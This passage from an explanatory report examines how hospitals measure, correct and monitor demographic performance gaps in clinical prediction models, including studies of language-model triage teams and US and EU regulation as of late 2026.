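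The strength of the reply depends on whether a score corresponds to the same risk in every group. If a score of 30% corresponds to a 19% risk in one group and a 30% risk in another, a single threshold already treats patients with equal risks differently. Recalibrating the scores within each group and then using one threshold for everyone corrects this. The hospital still uses group membership, which a court might examine, but it does so to treat patients with equal risks equally.

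Different thresholds are harder to defend when the probabilities are already correct. If equal error rates require flagging group A patients at a risk of 18% or more but group B patients only at 28% or more, a group B patient with a 25% risk goes without a test that a group A patient with the same risk would get. Supporters of different thresholds can answer that a fair model should miss the same share of ill patients in every group, or that recorded risk understates real need where doctors overlook disease. The second answer is better, but it is an argument for correcting the labels rather than using different thresholds.

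A hospital can sometimes avoid the dispute by adjusting for the cause of the difference in scores instead of the patient's group. If portable X-ray machines raise scores, it can recalibrate by type of machine. The correction applies to every patient who has a portable X-ray, whatever their insurance, and doesn't depend on a race field that is often wrong or empty.

### Retraining: reweighting, separate models and more data

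If the model ranks one group's patients poorly, someone has to retrain it. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, compared the main ways of doing so on five prediction tasks. They used the records of 212,140 Stanford patients, 21,139 patients in MIMIC-III and 30,680 in eICU, and divided patients by age, sex, and race or ethnicity. The baseline was ordinary training on everyone. They tested four alternatives:

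- training a separate model for each group;
- sampling equal numbers from each group during training;
- training many versions and keeping the one with the best result for its worst-served group;
- distributionally robust optimisation, which repeatedly gives more weight to whichever group the model currently serves worst.

With few exceptions, none of these training methods beat ordinary training, whether overall, for the worst-served group or for any other group. One exception was equal sampling, which improved the calibration of predictions of in-hospital death for Black patients, who made up under 4% of the Stanford data. Distributionally robust optimisation sometimes made performance worse. When patients were grouped by age, it lowered the AUROC and worsened calibration, particularly for younger patients.

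Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving a model for a particular group probably requires data from more patients in that group, or new inputs that make the outcome easier to predict. They worked mostly with large datasets and flexible models, and note that reweighting might help more with small cohorts or extreme imbalance.

Separate models look attractive because each one can learn how a disease appears in its own group. Liu and Luo (2021), in *Assessing Social Determinants-Related Performance Bias of Machine Learning Models*, tried this for hyperchloremia, an excess of chloride in the blood that often follows large infusions of fluid. From 33,330 intensive care stays in MIMIC-III, they trained four kinds of model on everyone, then trained each kind again on ten groups separately. Only 8 of the 40 group-specific models did better for their group than the model trained on everyone, and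 only marginally. These are the results for XGBoost, the best kind:

| Group | Stays used to train the group's own model | AUROC, model trained on everyone | AUROC, group's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | 12,995 | 0.799 | 0.796 |
| Black | 2,338 | 0.811 | 0.796 |
| Medicaid | 2,060 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Hispanic | 826 | 0.793 | 0.743 |

The Hispanic-only model had an AUROC of 0.99 on its own training data, so it had largely memorised those 826 stays. A model trained on all patients does better because most of what predicts hyperchloremia, such as the first day's chloride level, is the same in every group. Training on one group's data alone hurts smaller groups more, and those are usually the groups a hospital is worried about.

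Collecting more data is slow, and more records won't help much if they all lack the variable that determines the outcome. Najafi and colleagues suspected this was true of readmission in the oldest patients, for whom information about help at home might improve predictions more than data from additional patients.

### Removing social information from the representation

Where tests show that a model relies on a shortcut, developers can try to remove the information from the representation. The usual method is adversarial training. It adds a second classifier $a$, the adversary, which predicts the attribute from the representation $f(x)$ while the main classifier $h$ predicts the disease:

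$$\min_{f,\,h}\;\max_{a}\;\; L_{\text{disease}}\bigl(h(f(x))\bigr) - \lambda\, L_{\text{attribute}}\bigl(a(f(x))\bigr)$$

Each round of training has two steps. The first adjusts the adversary to reduce its error $L_{\text{attribute}}$. The second adjusts the encoder and the main classifier to reduce the disease error while increasing the adversary's error. If this works, the adversary predicts the attribute little better than chance. The developer sets $\lambda$ according to how much accuracy they are prepared to lose. Brown and colleagues' shortcut test uses the same mechanism to push an encoder to discard information about age.

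*Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities*, a 2026 study, applied the method to frozen image encoders. It used INSPECT, a dataset that pairs CT scans of the lung arteries with health records, to diagnose pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) and to make seven predictions about later outcomes. The largest gaps were between age groups in all eight tasks. Underdiagnosis rates were 63% to 80% for patients aged 18 to 40, and 31% to 41% for those aged 75 to 90.

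Adversarial training cut the age gap from 0.333 to 0.069 with the encoder MedImageInsight, while lowering AUROC by only 0.011. It did not reliably reduce the gap with BiomedCLIP. The paper suggests that an embedding has to be rich enough for training to separate age from disease. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) also reports removing age and sex from CT embeddings without hurting predictions.

The gap in detection rates between young and old patients can narrow because the model detects more disease in young patients or because it misses more in old ones. Only the first is an improvement, so a hospital should check the rate in each group.

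#### Whether the correction lasts at another hospital

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how well such corrections work on new datasets. They trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on MIMIC-CXR, with methods including ordinary training, reweighting and adversarial removal, then tested them on five other datasets, including one from Spain and one from Vietnam.

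On the Boston data, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 percentage points in the rate of missed cases between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. Reweighting and adversarial training could close this gap at a similar AUROC. But for the "no finding" label, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age.

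A model's fairness in Boston was a poor guide to its fairness elsewhere. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of finding and attribute. In five, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on the other collections, and in three more the relation was positive but weak. An unchanged model can also become unfair when it is used somewhere new. One trained at Stanford misclassified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate there, but in Boston the rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for women.

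Adversarial removal nevertheless gave the smallest average gaps on the new data of all the methods compared. Choosing the model with the least demographic information also worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. A hospital that buys a corrected model therefore has some reason to prefer this kind of correction, but it still has to measure the gaps among its own patients.

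#### What removal can erase

Some information that identifies a group, such as signs of age, may also be information about disease. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of completely removing a group attribute when the disease is more common in one group.

If the representation has the same distribution in both groups, the model must flag the same share of each. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are ill in one group and 400 of 1,000 in the other, and the model flags 300 in each. Even with perfect ranking, it raises 100 false alarms in the first group and misses 100 ill patients in the second. In general, if $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the shares of wrong predictions in the two groups and $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ the prevalences, then

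$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

A milder version removes the attribute only among patients with the same diagnosis. The groups can then differ in how many patients the model flags, and error rates come out equal. Parikh and colleagues compared both versions on CheXpert, after deleting half the women with each condition to make prevalence differ by sex. These are the results for oedema (fluid in the lungs):

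| Measure | Ordinary training | Sex removed completely | Sex removed within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for oedema | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AUROC of the best probe for sex | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Equalized-odds difference | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gap between calibration intercepts | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

Both versions made error rates more equal but damaged calibration. With an intercept gap of 0.80, a score that corresponds to a 20% risk in one sex corresponds to about 36% in the other. Complete removal did worse on non-medical data. In a Dutch dataset, it raised the equalized-odds difference from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71.

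No method removed the attribute entirely, and the paper suggests that earlier studies found benefits partly because they did not remove it completely. It also found that ordinary training encodes more demographic information than prediction requires. Both results favour weakening this information rather than trying to eliminate it and, if it is removed at all, removing it within each diagnosis.

A similar worry arises when developers adapt a health record model to a new hospital by discarding whatever differs between the two sites. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* that this can erase meaningful patterns in patient subgroups. Their method, ExtraCare, splits the representation into a part that predicts the outcome and a part that identifies the site. It then uses a sparse autoencoder to link each part to medical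 concepts, so doctors can see what the adaptation sets aside.

### Race as an input

A model that receives race as an explicit input is easier to change, because its developers can delete the field. The best argument for keeping it comes from decision theory. Let $B$ be the benefit of flagging a patient who is ill and $C$ the harm of flagging one who is not. Flagging a patient with risk $r$ then has an expected gain of

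$$rB - (1-r)C = (B+C)(r-t), \qquad t = \frac{C}{B+C}$$

so a hospital should flag patients whose risk exceeds $t$. Suppose $t$ is 2%, as in UTICalc, and that children with otherwise identical data have a 1.5% risk in one group and a 3% risk in the other. A model without race might give them all 2.2% and send every one of them for a catheter, including those in the first group, for whom the expected harm outweighs the benefit. More accurate risks lead to better decisions for the members of each group, judged by their own interests.

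Race changes the decision only for patients whose two estimates fall on opposite sides of $t$. By the same formula, these patients gain little from the better decision, because their true risk is usually close to $t$.

Anderson and colleagues checked this on UTICalc by comparing the 2018 version with the 2022 one, which replaced race with previous urinary infections and the duration of the fever. The new version's sensitivity was more equal between Black children and others. Its advice changed for about a quarter of the 292 children tested. It newly recommended catheterization for 27 Black children and 8 others, and stopped recommending it for 7 Black children and 35 others.

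Average expected utility barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499. The gap in utility between Black and other children roughly halved, from 0.015 to 0.007. Anderson and colleagues report that change as not significant (p = 0.44), but it is about three times its reported bootstrap standard deviation, so their conclusion that fairness in outcomes did not improve is shaky. They also based the utilities on what insurers and families pay, which may not reflect much of a child's discomfort. Dropping race did no measurable harm overall, perhaps because the two new inputs made up for its removal.

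#### Race and emergency admissions

The argument for including race depends on the recorded outcome meaning the same thing in every group. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) studied a case where this is doubtful. Using 376,211 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV, they predicted hospital admission from the main complaint, vital signs, age, sex, urgency and means of arrival. They trained the same neural network with and without race, using matching initial weights and the same batches of data, and repeated this 50 times.

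Adding race moved the AUROC from 0.838 to 0.839. The error rates changed much more:

| Group | Admitted | Sensitivity without race | Sensitivity with race | False positive rate without race | False positive rate with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.4% | 0.647 | 0.654 | 17% | 18% |
| Black | 28.6% | 0.535 | 0.432 | 11% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 25.0% | 0.489 | 0.389 | 10% | 6% |

Among Black patients in the validation data, the model with race flagged about 735 fewer of those doctors admitted and about 770 fewer of those they sent home. When Licoppe and colleagues shuffled the race labels before giving them to the trained model, the shifts between racial groups almost vanished, so the race field had caused them.

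Adding race made the model fairer by another standard, the share of flags that were correct. The published rates imply that this share rose from 65% to 71% for Black patients and stayed at 74% for white patients. This is Chouldechova's conflict again, and it arises here because Black patients had a lower recorded admission rate.

The choice between these standards depends on why doctors admitted fewer Black patients. If more of these patients' visits were for minor problems, their lower scores are correct. If doctors sent home Black patients whom they would have admitted had they been white, the model has learned to do the same. We cannot tell which from the data, which contain the doctors' decisions but not what the patients needed. Licoppe and colleagues recommend leaving race out of such models until someone has evaluated its effect, and suggest that race may be better suited to auditing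 than to prediction. A more thorough remedy would be to change what the model predicts, for example to whether a patient needed urgent treatment within a day.

Using race as an input is easier to defend when the outcome doesn't depend on a doctor's discretion and race adds information that no better measurement could provide, but few models meet both conditions.

### Social variables as inputs

If race stands in for income, housing and access to care, developers could use those factors directly. In their study of MIMIC-IV and county statistics, Yang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of prostate cancer studies. It found that Black patients had higher death rates than white patients in studies that took little account of social factors, but lower death rates in studies that took more account of them.

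Neighbourhood data have been less useful for prediction. Yang and colleagues added county-level statistics to models that predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and death within a year for 42,665 intensive care patients. Models using only the statistics had an AUROC below 0.60, and adding the statistics to medical record data did not improve the AUROC. The same was true for readmission in All of Us, whose patients come from many more places.

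For deaths in hospital, however, one set of county statistics reduced the expected calibration error from 0.11 to 0.03 and the false positive rate from 9% to 4%, but sensitivity also fell. Yang and colleagues also studied five groups of patients with diabetes, including Black, elderly and non-English-speaking patients, and report that social data can help some of them. Their tables show 19 significant improvements and 14 significant deteriorations out of 405 comparisons, with seven of each for Black patients. About 20 significant results would appear by chance at the 5% level, so this is weak evidence that county data make models fairer.

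A county average is a poor guide to one patient, and for someone already in intensive care, test results matter more than the local unemployment rate. Yang and colleagues expect data on individuals to work better, since earlier studies using such data generally reported gains. The county data were more useful for dividing patients into groups to audit.

Using social factors as inputs also carries some of the risks of using race. If poor patients get less care, a model that predicts care from income will predict less care for them.

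### The movement to remove race from clinical tools

Clinicians have been having this debate about much simpler formulas. The standard equation for kidney function used to multiply the estimate by about 1.16 for Black patients. Patients can join the US transplant waiting list when their estimate falls to 20, so a Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 was recorded as 21 and could not yet join. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes how the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants.

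A 2021 equation for estimating kidney function leaves out race, but McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems have adopted it unevenly. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging a national switch to race-free estimates for medication decisions. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) finds that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools.

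In the Philadelphia area, a coalition of health systems has stopped adjusting for race in tests of kidney and lung function, a calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean, and guidelines on anaemia in pregnancy. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) credits the effort with 63 kidney transplants in 2023. Progress in New York City has been slower. According to the Digital Medicine Society, eight institutions there chose to work on lung function tests, and five were still planning in 2024.

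One reason for the delay, according to the California Health Care Foundation (CHCF), is that clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and payers share responsibility for these tools, which makes coordinated action difficult. Some people also object that a formula without race may be less precise. DiMe replies that hospitals should use specific, well-supported factors instead of broad racial categories, though this works only where such a factor exists and has been measured.

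The movement accepts some uses of race. Medical Xpress (2024) describes the American Medical Association's call to end the misuse of race as a stand-in for biology, and also describes "reparative" approaches that use race as a social category to redress past harm.

Race may also continue to influence decisions after it is deleted from a formula. Hospitals in New York found that their staff hardly used the calculator for births after a caesarean, but that race often influenced how they counselled patients. Similarly, a neural network that reads X-rays or notes can recover much of what a deleted field contained.

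### Not using the model for some patients

Sometimes no correction is good enough. *A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models*, which also uses INSPECT, reports that models built on two of the three encoders had an AUROC of 0.508 for younger patients. With an AUROC that low, a threshold that caught 80% of ill patients would also flag about 79% of healthy ones. The hospital would do better to stop using the model for patients under 40 and have doctors assess them as they did before.

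Patients excluded from a model lose its benefits, such as a faster reading of their scans, and its developers are under less pressure to improve it. Staff may also mistake a missing score for a low one, so the software should show that the model doesn't cover the patient.

A rule that excludes Black or Medicaid patients would meet the same objections as a separate threshold, even though doctors are used to tests that are valid only for certain ages. A rule based on each patient's data is easier to justify. The hospital could withhold the score from anyone whose record has too few entries, or whose X-ray came from a type of machine on which the model performs badly. If most of the excluded patients are poor, the hospital should treat the rule as temporary and collect the data needed to include them.

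## Deciding on deployment and checking afterwards

After a hospital has measured a model's performance gaps between patient groups, looked for their causes and perhaps fixed some of them, it must still decide whether to deploy the model. If it bought the model, it may have little evidence beyond the vendor's overall performance figures.

### Why test each group before use

An overall figure can hide poor performance in one group. If a model's sensitivity is 82% for nine tenths of the patients with a disease and 62% for the rest, the overall figure is still 80%. Results from elsewhere can't replace a local test, because the first Epic sepsis model ranked patients fairly well at some hospitals in a network and barely better than chance at others. Leaving race and insurance out of the data doesn't guarantee equal performance either, because a neural network can detect traces of both in an X-ray.

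Testing a model delays its use, and if the model helps most patients, the delay harms them. Suppose a pneumonia model would get 10 patients a month treated sooner. A three-month trial would then delay treatment for 30 patients. But much of the testing causes no delay, because the hospital can run the model on old records while its technicians are still installing the software. The hospital is also only assuming that the model helps until someone has measured the benefit locally.

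A model that performs unequally across groups may still be better than the care patients get now. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff misjudged the urgency of about a third of the most urgent cases. Black men were 41% more likely than white women to get too low a priority. A model that halved this difference could be worth using. The hospital should therefore measure its current care in each group too, so that it can compare the model with that care rather than with a perfect standard.

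Testing a model requires an analyst with access to the records and, if the labels are doubtful, specialists to re-examine patients. Small hospitals and those that treat mostly poor patients can least afford this, even though a model built elsewhere is especially likely to fit their patients badly. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, proposes a tiered approach for such hospitals and supplies a checklist to use before buying a model. Small hospitals could also pool their records for a joint test, which would give more stable estimates for small patient groups but could miss a problem that only one of the hospitals has.

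Small groups and missing data limit what a test can establish. With 10 ill patients in a group, the minimum detectable difference can exceed 30 points, and no analysis will change that. Even so, a hospital learns more about these patients by running the test than by skipping it. Where race is often missing, the evaluator can still compare all patients by age, insurance and care setting.

### Setting the criteria in advance

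Before anyone sees the results, the hospital should write down which groups it will compare, which measures and threshold it will use, how large a shortfall it will accept, and what it will do if a group exceeds that shortfall. Otherwise, whoever sets the acceptable shortfall can nearly always choose one that the model meets.

A margin is easier to judge as a number of patients. If 400 Medicaid patients a year have pneumonia, sensitivity that is five percentage points lower means 20 more missed cases. That might be tolerable if a missed case means a radiologist reads the X-ray two hours later, but not if the patient goes home untreated. Doctors, and patients from the groups concerned, are better placed to judge this than the analyst.

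The margin can apply to the gap between groups or to each group's shortfall from a target. Using a target avoids two problems with using the gap. A model that misses half the cases in every group has no gap, and a hospital can close a gap by making the model perform worse for the better-served group. A target needs to be paired with a limit on false positives, since a model that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100%. If doctors will use the predicted probability itself, the hospital also needs a limit on calibration error.

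### From old records to a silent trial

The first test uses the hospital's own past patients. The evaluator has to give the model only the data that existed at the time of each prediction. Otherwise the model may appear to predict an illness that doctors had already started to treat.

In a silent trial, the model then receives live data and produces scores, but staff don't see them and care continues as before. This can reveal faults that old records don't show. A laboratory result may reach the software two hours after the time stamped on it, or the software may reject images from a new portable machine. Suppose the model fails to produce a score for 2% of privately insured patients and 9% of Medicaid patients, and flags 80% of the ill patients it does score in both groups. Auditors who check only the scored patients would see no gap, but the model finds 78% of all ill patients with private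 insurance and 73% of those with Medicaid.

The trial should last until it includes enough ill patients in the main groups, rather than for a fixed number of weeks. During the trial, the hospital generates warnings about real patients, but nobody reads them. This is defensible only while nobody knows whether the warnings are any good.

A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to alerts. Nurses might act quickly on alerts about some patients and dismiss alerts about others, perhaps because a patient can't describe the symptoms in English. To find out, the hospital can turn on alerts in one department first and compare how soon patients in each group get treatment after an alert.

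### An invented decision with three groups

A hospital wants to use a pneumonia model to decide which chest X-rays radiologists look at first. It has set a target sensitivity of 80% and a margin of five points, so each insurance group has to reach at least 75%. A group passes if its whole 95% confidence interval is above 75%, and fails if the whole interval is below. Two years of local records give these results:

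| Group | Patients with pneumonia | Flagged | Sensitivity | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 1,600 | 1,312 | 82% | 80% to 84% | Passes |
| Medicaid | 900 | 621 | 69% | 66% to 72% | Fails |
| Uninsured | 40 | 31 | 78% | 65% to 90% | Too few to tell |
| All | 2,540 | 1,964 | 77% | 76% to 79% | Would pass |

A hospital that looked only at the last row would have approved the model.

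If false positives are also within their limit, the result is good enough to start a silent trial in privately insured patients and then use this version of the software for them at this threshold. A new version would need a new test.

The hospital should not launch the model for any patients until it has found and fixed the cause of the failure in Medicaid patients. If it used the model only for privately insured patients, the software could move their X-rays to the front of the queue, and everyone else would wait longer, including Medicaid patients. Limiting use to one group can work for a tool like UTICalc, whose advice about one child doesn't affect the care of the next.

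Lowering the threshold for everyone might bring Medicaid patients above 75%, but it would also cause more false alarms in all three groups. If the hospital chooses a new threshold because it works on these records, it has to test that threshold on other patients, and it can use those in the silent trial.

The measured sensitivity for uninsured patients is above 75%, but the true sensitivity could easily be 65%. If the true sensitivity is 80%, the hospital would need about 500 uninsured patients with pneumonia for the model to have an 80% chance of passing. At 20 a year, that would take 25 years. Instead of waiting, the hospital can either combine its data with other hospitals' data or add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model, such as a time limit for a radiologist to read every unflagged X-ray. It should tell staff that nobody knows how well the model works for uninsured patients.

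If a hospital counted every patient group with inconclusive results as a failure, it would never deploy a model, because some group is always too small to test. Counting these groups as passes would be worse, because the hospital could then pass any group by collecting less data on it.

### Monitoring a model in use

Outcomes are harder to interpret once staff act on the alerts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, of whom 50 would do so without treatment, and misses another 10 who deteriorate. If prompt treatment prevents deterioration in 20 of the 50, only 30 alerts will look correct in the records. The PPV will appear to be 30% instead of 50%, and the sensitivity 75% (30 of 40) instead of 83% (50 of 60). If nurses respond faster to alerts about privately insured patients, those patients will benefit most, but the model will appear to get worse for them.

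Flagged patients may also get more tests, so doctors find more of their illnesses. To measure what the model misses, the hospital has to re-examine a random sample of unflagged patients in each group, as it would to check for biased labels.

Some faults show up long before patients' outcomes are known. The share of patients without a score, the average score and the number of alerts in each group can change within days of a software update. A fall in sensitivity takes longer to detect. A hospital needs about 125 ill patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. In the invented hospital, reaching that number would take just over three months for Medicaid patients and six years for uninsured ones.

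The hospital should repeat the full test when the vendor changes the model, when a department replaces its machines or when the definition of the disease changes. It should also repeat the test when Medicaid eligibility changes, because that can alter who the Medicaid patients are. Somebody needs the authority to switch the model off, and staff need to know how to work without it.

### Why the whole system needs testing

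Each part of a system can pass a test that the whole system would fail. Suppose one model selects patients for an X-ray and a second classifies the images. Each has a sensitivity of 90% in group A and 86% in group B, a four-point gap that is within a five-point limit. If the two models' misses are independent, together they find 81% of ill patients in group A but only 74% in group B, a gap of seven points.

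In some newer clinical systems, several language models discuss a case before recommending anything, so they can influence one another. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied two such models negotiating hospital triage over three rounds. They propose treating fairness as something that emerges from the exchange, whereas most research treats it as a property of a single model.

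Single language models can already change their recommendations on triage, tests or treatment based on a patient's background, even when the clinical details are identical. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that nine models sometimes did this when researchers gave them 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds.

#### Teams of language models in emergency triage

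In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested what happens to such a difference when models work in a team. They took 120 real cases from the emergency records in MIMIC-IV and wrote five versions of each, which differed only in whether the patient was described as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or with no race given. The main outcome was the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level triage scale on which 1 is the most urgent.

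Each team consisted of five copies of one language model. The copies first answered independently, then read one another's answers and revised their own over two rounds. A final step combined the five answers into one decision. The researchers tested five models (Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama) with four ways of sharing answers: every copy reads all the others, each reads its two neighbours in a ring, each reads only the previous one in a chain, or a central copy exchanges answers with the other four. They ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

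Working alone, the models gave the Black and white versions of a case different triage levels in 6% to 11% of comparisons. In most of these, they rated the Black version as more urgent. Llama, for example, did so 99 times and rated the white version as more urgent 11 times. The teams also rated the Black version as more urgent on average, in all 20 combinations and in 57 of the 60 separate runs. The other three runs showed no gap.

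The table gives each model's average gap across the four ways of sharing answers, calculated from the paper's results. A positive number means the Black version was more urgent.

| Model | Gap in first answers | Gap in team decision | Gap after telling the models to correct their own bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.038 | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| Mistral | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| MedGemma | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.074 |
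| Phi-4 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.078 |
| Llama | 0.053 | 0.049 | 0.076 |

These gaps are small. A gap of 0.05 would mean, for example, that 5 in 100 Black versions were one level more urgent than the white version and the rest were the same. Discussion did not change the average gap over all 20 combinations, which was 0.044 both before and after.

The paper also reports, less convincingly, that at least one way of sharing answers amplifies each model's gap, and that the way differs between models. The copies give their first answers before they share anything, so the gap in those answers should differ across the four arrangements only by chance. For Mistral, it ranged from 0.022 to 0.086. With that much random variation, the increase in Qwen3's gap from 0.044 to 0.047 when all copies read all the others is no evidence of amplification. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and all the teams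 saw the same 120 cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 20 independent results would be.

Telling the final step to be fair, or deleting every word about race from its input, had little effect, changing the gap by no more than about 0.02. The final step could reproduce the gap without knowing the patient's race because the five triage levels it received already contained the difference. In a further run with Qwen3 and Mistral, the copies also explained their choices, and none of the 1,983 explanations in cases where the two versions ended with different triage levels mentioned race. Asking each copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

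Wang, Wang and Yang call this "disparity laundering". Each decision looks reasonable for that patient, and the difference appears only when someone compares the decisions for two versions of the same patient. An accuracy audit would have missed this difference. On the 60 cases with a known triage level, the teams were off by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average, and their errors on the Black and white versions differed by at most 0.044.

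Their remedy gives each of the five copies a different version of the patient. When every copy read all the others, the gap between the copy that saw the Black version and the copy that saw the white one was 67% to 94% smaller than the gap in an ordinary team's decisions. Because that comparison uses two different quantities, the reduction can also be measured against the ordinary team's gap at the same stage, where the smallest is about 58%. In the chain, where the five views are never combined, the gap widened in three of the five models.

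The mixed team's final decision can't depend on the patient's stated race, because the team always receives all five versions. Removing race from the text before the first model reads it has the same effect and is much simpler, and the paper reports about the same accuracy. Neither method necessarily helps when other details in the notes, such as neighbourhood or language, reveal a patient's background.

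An audit that gave each model both versions of a case would have found the racial difference without testing any teams. Testing the whole system also showed that plausible repairs to the last step did not work. The paper has weaker evidence that teams can create new differences. In teams with a central copy, a tendency to order more imaging for men appeared during the discussion, but it was based on ten cases and had disappeared by the final decision.

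It is debatable whether triaging Black patients as more urgent is harmful, since staff tend to give Black men too low a priority. Wang, Wang and Yang argue that it is, because it takes staff and beds from other patients, exposes Black patients to unnecessary tests, and makes care depend on identity instead of need. A hospital could partly settle this by checking whether the model's more urgent ratings correct its staff's errors or add different ones. The study examined only the model's recommendations, and a full test would include how nurses act on them.

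### What the rules require in late 2026

In the United States, the most direct legal duty falls on hospitals. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* applies the ban on discrimination in Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act to tools that support decisions about patients' care. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. They must also take steps to mitigate discrimination, according to the American Dental Association's ADA News. *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the rule covers even a paper flowchart for triage.

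The rule fits learned representations poorly. An X-ray model receives pixels and no field for race, so a hospital could reasonably conclude that the duty to identify tools doesn't apply to it, even though the general ban does. Insurance and income are not protected characteristics, so the failure for Medicaid patients in the invented example would break the rule only if it also amounted to discrimination by a characteristic such as race or disability.

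Hospitals have had to comply since May 2025, but the American College of Radiology noted that year that changing priorities and a reorganisation at HHS had made enforcement uncertain. A federal court has since struck down parts of the wider regulation. That judgment concerns gender identity, as HHS (2026) told hospitals in June, so it is no reason to think that the duties on race, age or disability have lapsed.

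HHS has also changed how it enforces Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, explains that the older regulations covered policies with a discriminatory effect as well as those with a discriminatory purpose. In July 2026, HHS ended liability for discriminatory effects alone, though it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. Section 1557 bases its ban on racial discrimination on Title VI, so hospitals may be under less pressure to look for unintended gaps. HHS also objects to pressing hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic", which makes separate thresholds by race look even riskier.

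Hospitals are losing a source of information about the models they buy. A federal rule from late 2023 required developers of certified health record software to disclose 31 facts about how each predictive tool was built, tested and maintained (The Regulatory Review, *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, 2026). Developers also had to publish how they managed each tool's risks (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024).

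On October 26, 2026, ONC, the HHS office for health information technology, released a rule that abolishes these "model cards". Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it also removes the risk management requirements and that the whole rule should save $1.55 billion. ONC had proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule drops only 14, but it still ends model cards. Under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the changes take effect 60 days after publication, in late December. Vendors can still supply the information, and a hospital can make it a condition of purchase. Runquist offers sample contract clauses for this.

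The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, issued draft guidance in January 2025 that recommends reporting an AI device's performance by subgroup. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, and many prediction models inside health record software never go through FDA review.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs outside certification. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028.

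Researchers have written voluntary standards. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on prediction models, papers should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. PROBAST+AI, from 2025, helps readers judge whether a study's design could have biased its results and whether the results apply to their own patients. The STANDING Together recommendations are that those who compile a dataset should document who is in it, who is missing and how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity, and that those who use it should check how a model performs in the groups at risk.

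### How often hospitals and manufacturers test

In *Health Affairs*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to test, so patients at poorer hospitals were more likely to be assessed with a model their hospital had not tested.

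In a later ONC survey, about three quarters of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 reported evaluating it for bias. That could mean anything from a full audit with confidence intervals to a brief look at the vendor's figures by sex.

Manufacturers publish less. The review cited by Bissoto and colleagues found that very few approved AI devices come with any information on race or socioeconomic status. Research has also concentrated on the stages before deployment. Wang and colleagues reviewed 20 empirical studies published by April 2022. Almost all considered equity when designing and developing a model, but only two considered it when deploying one.
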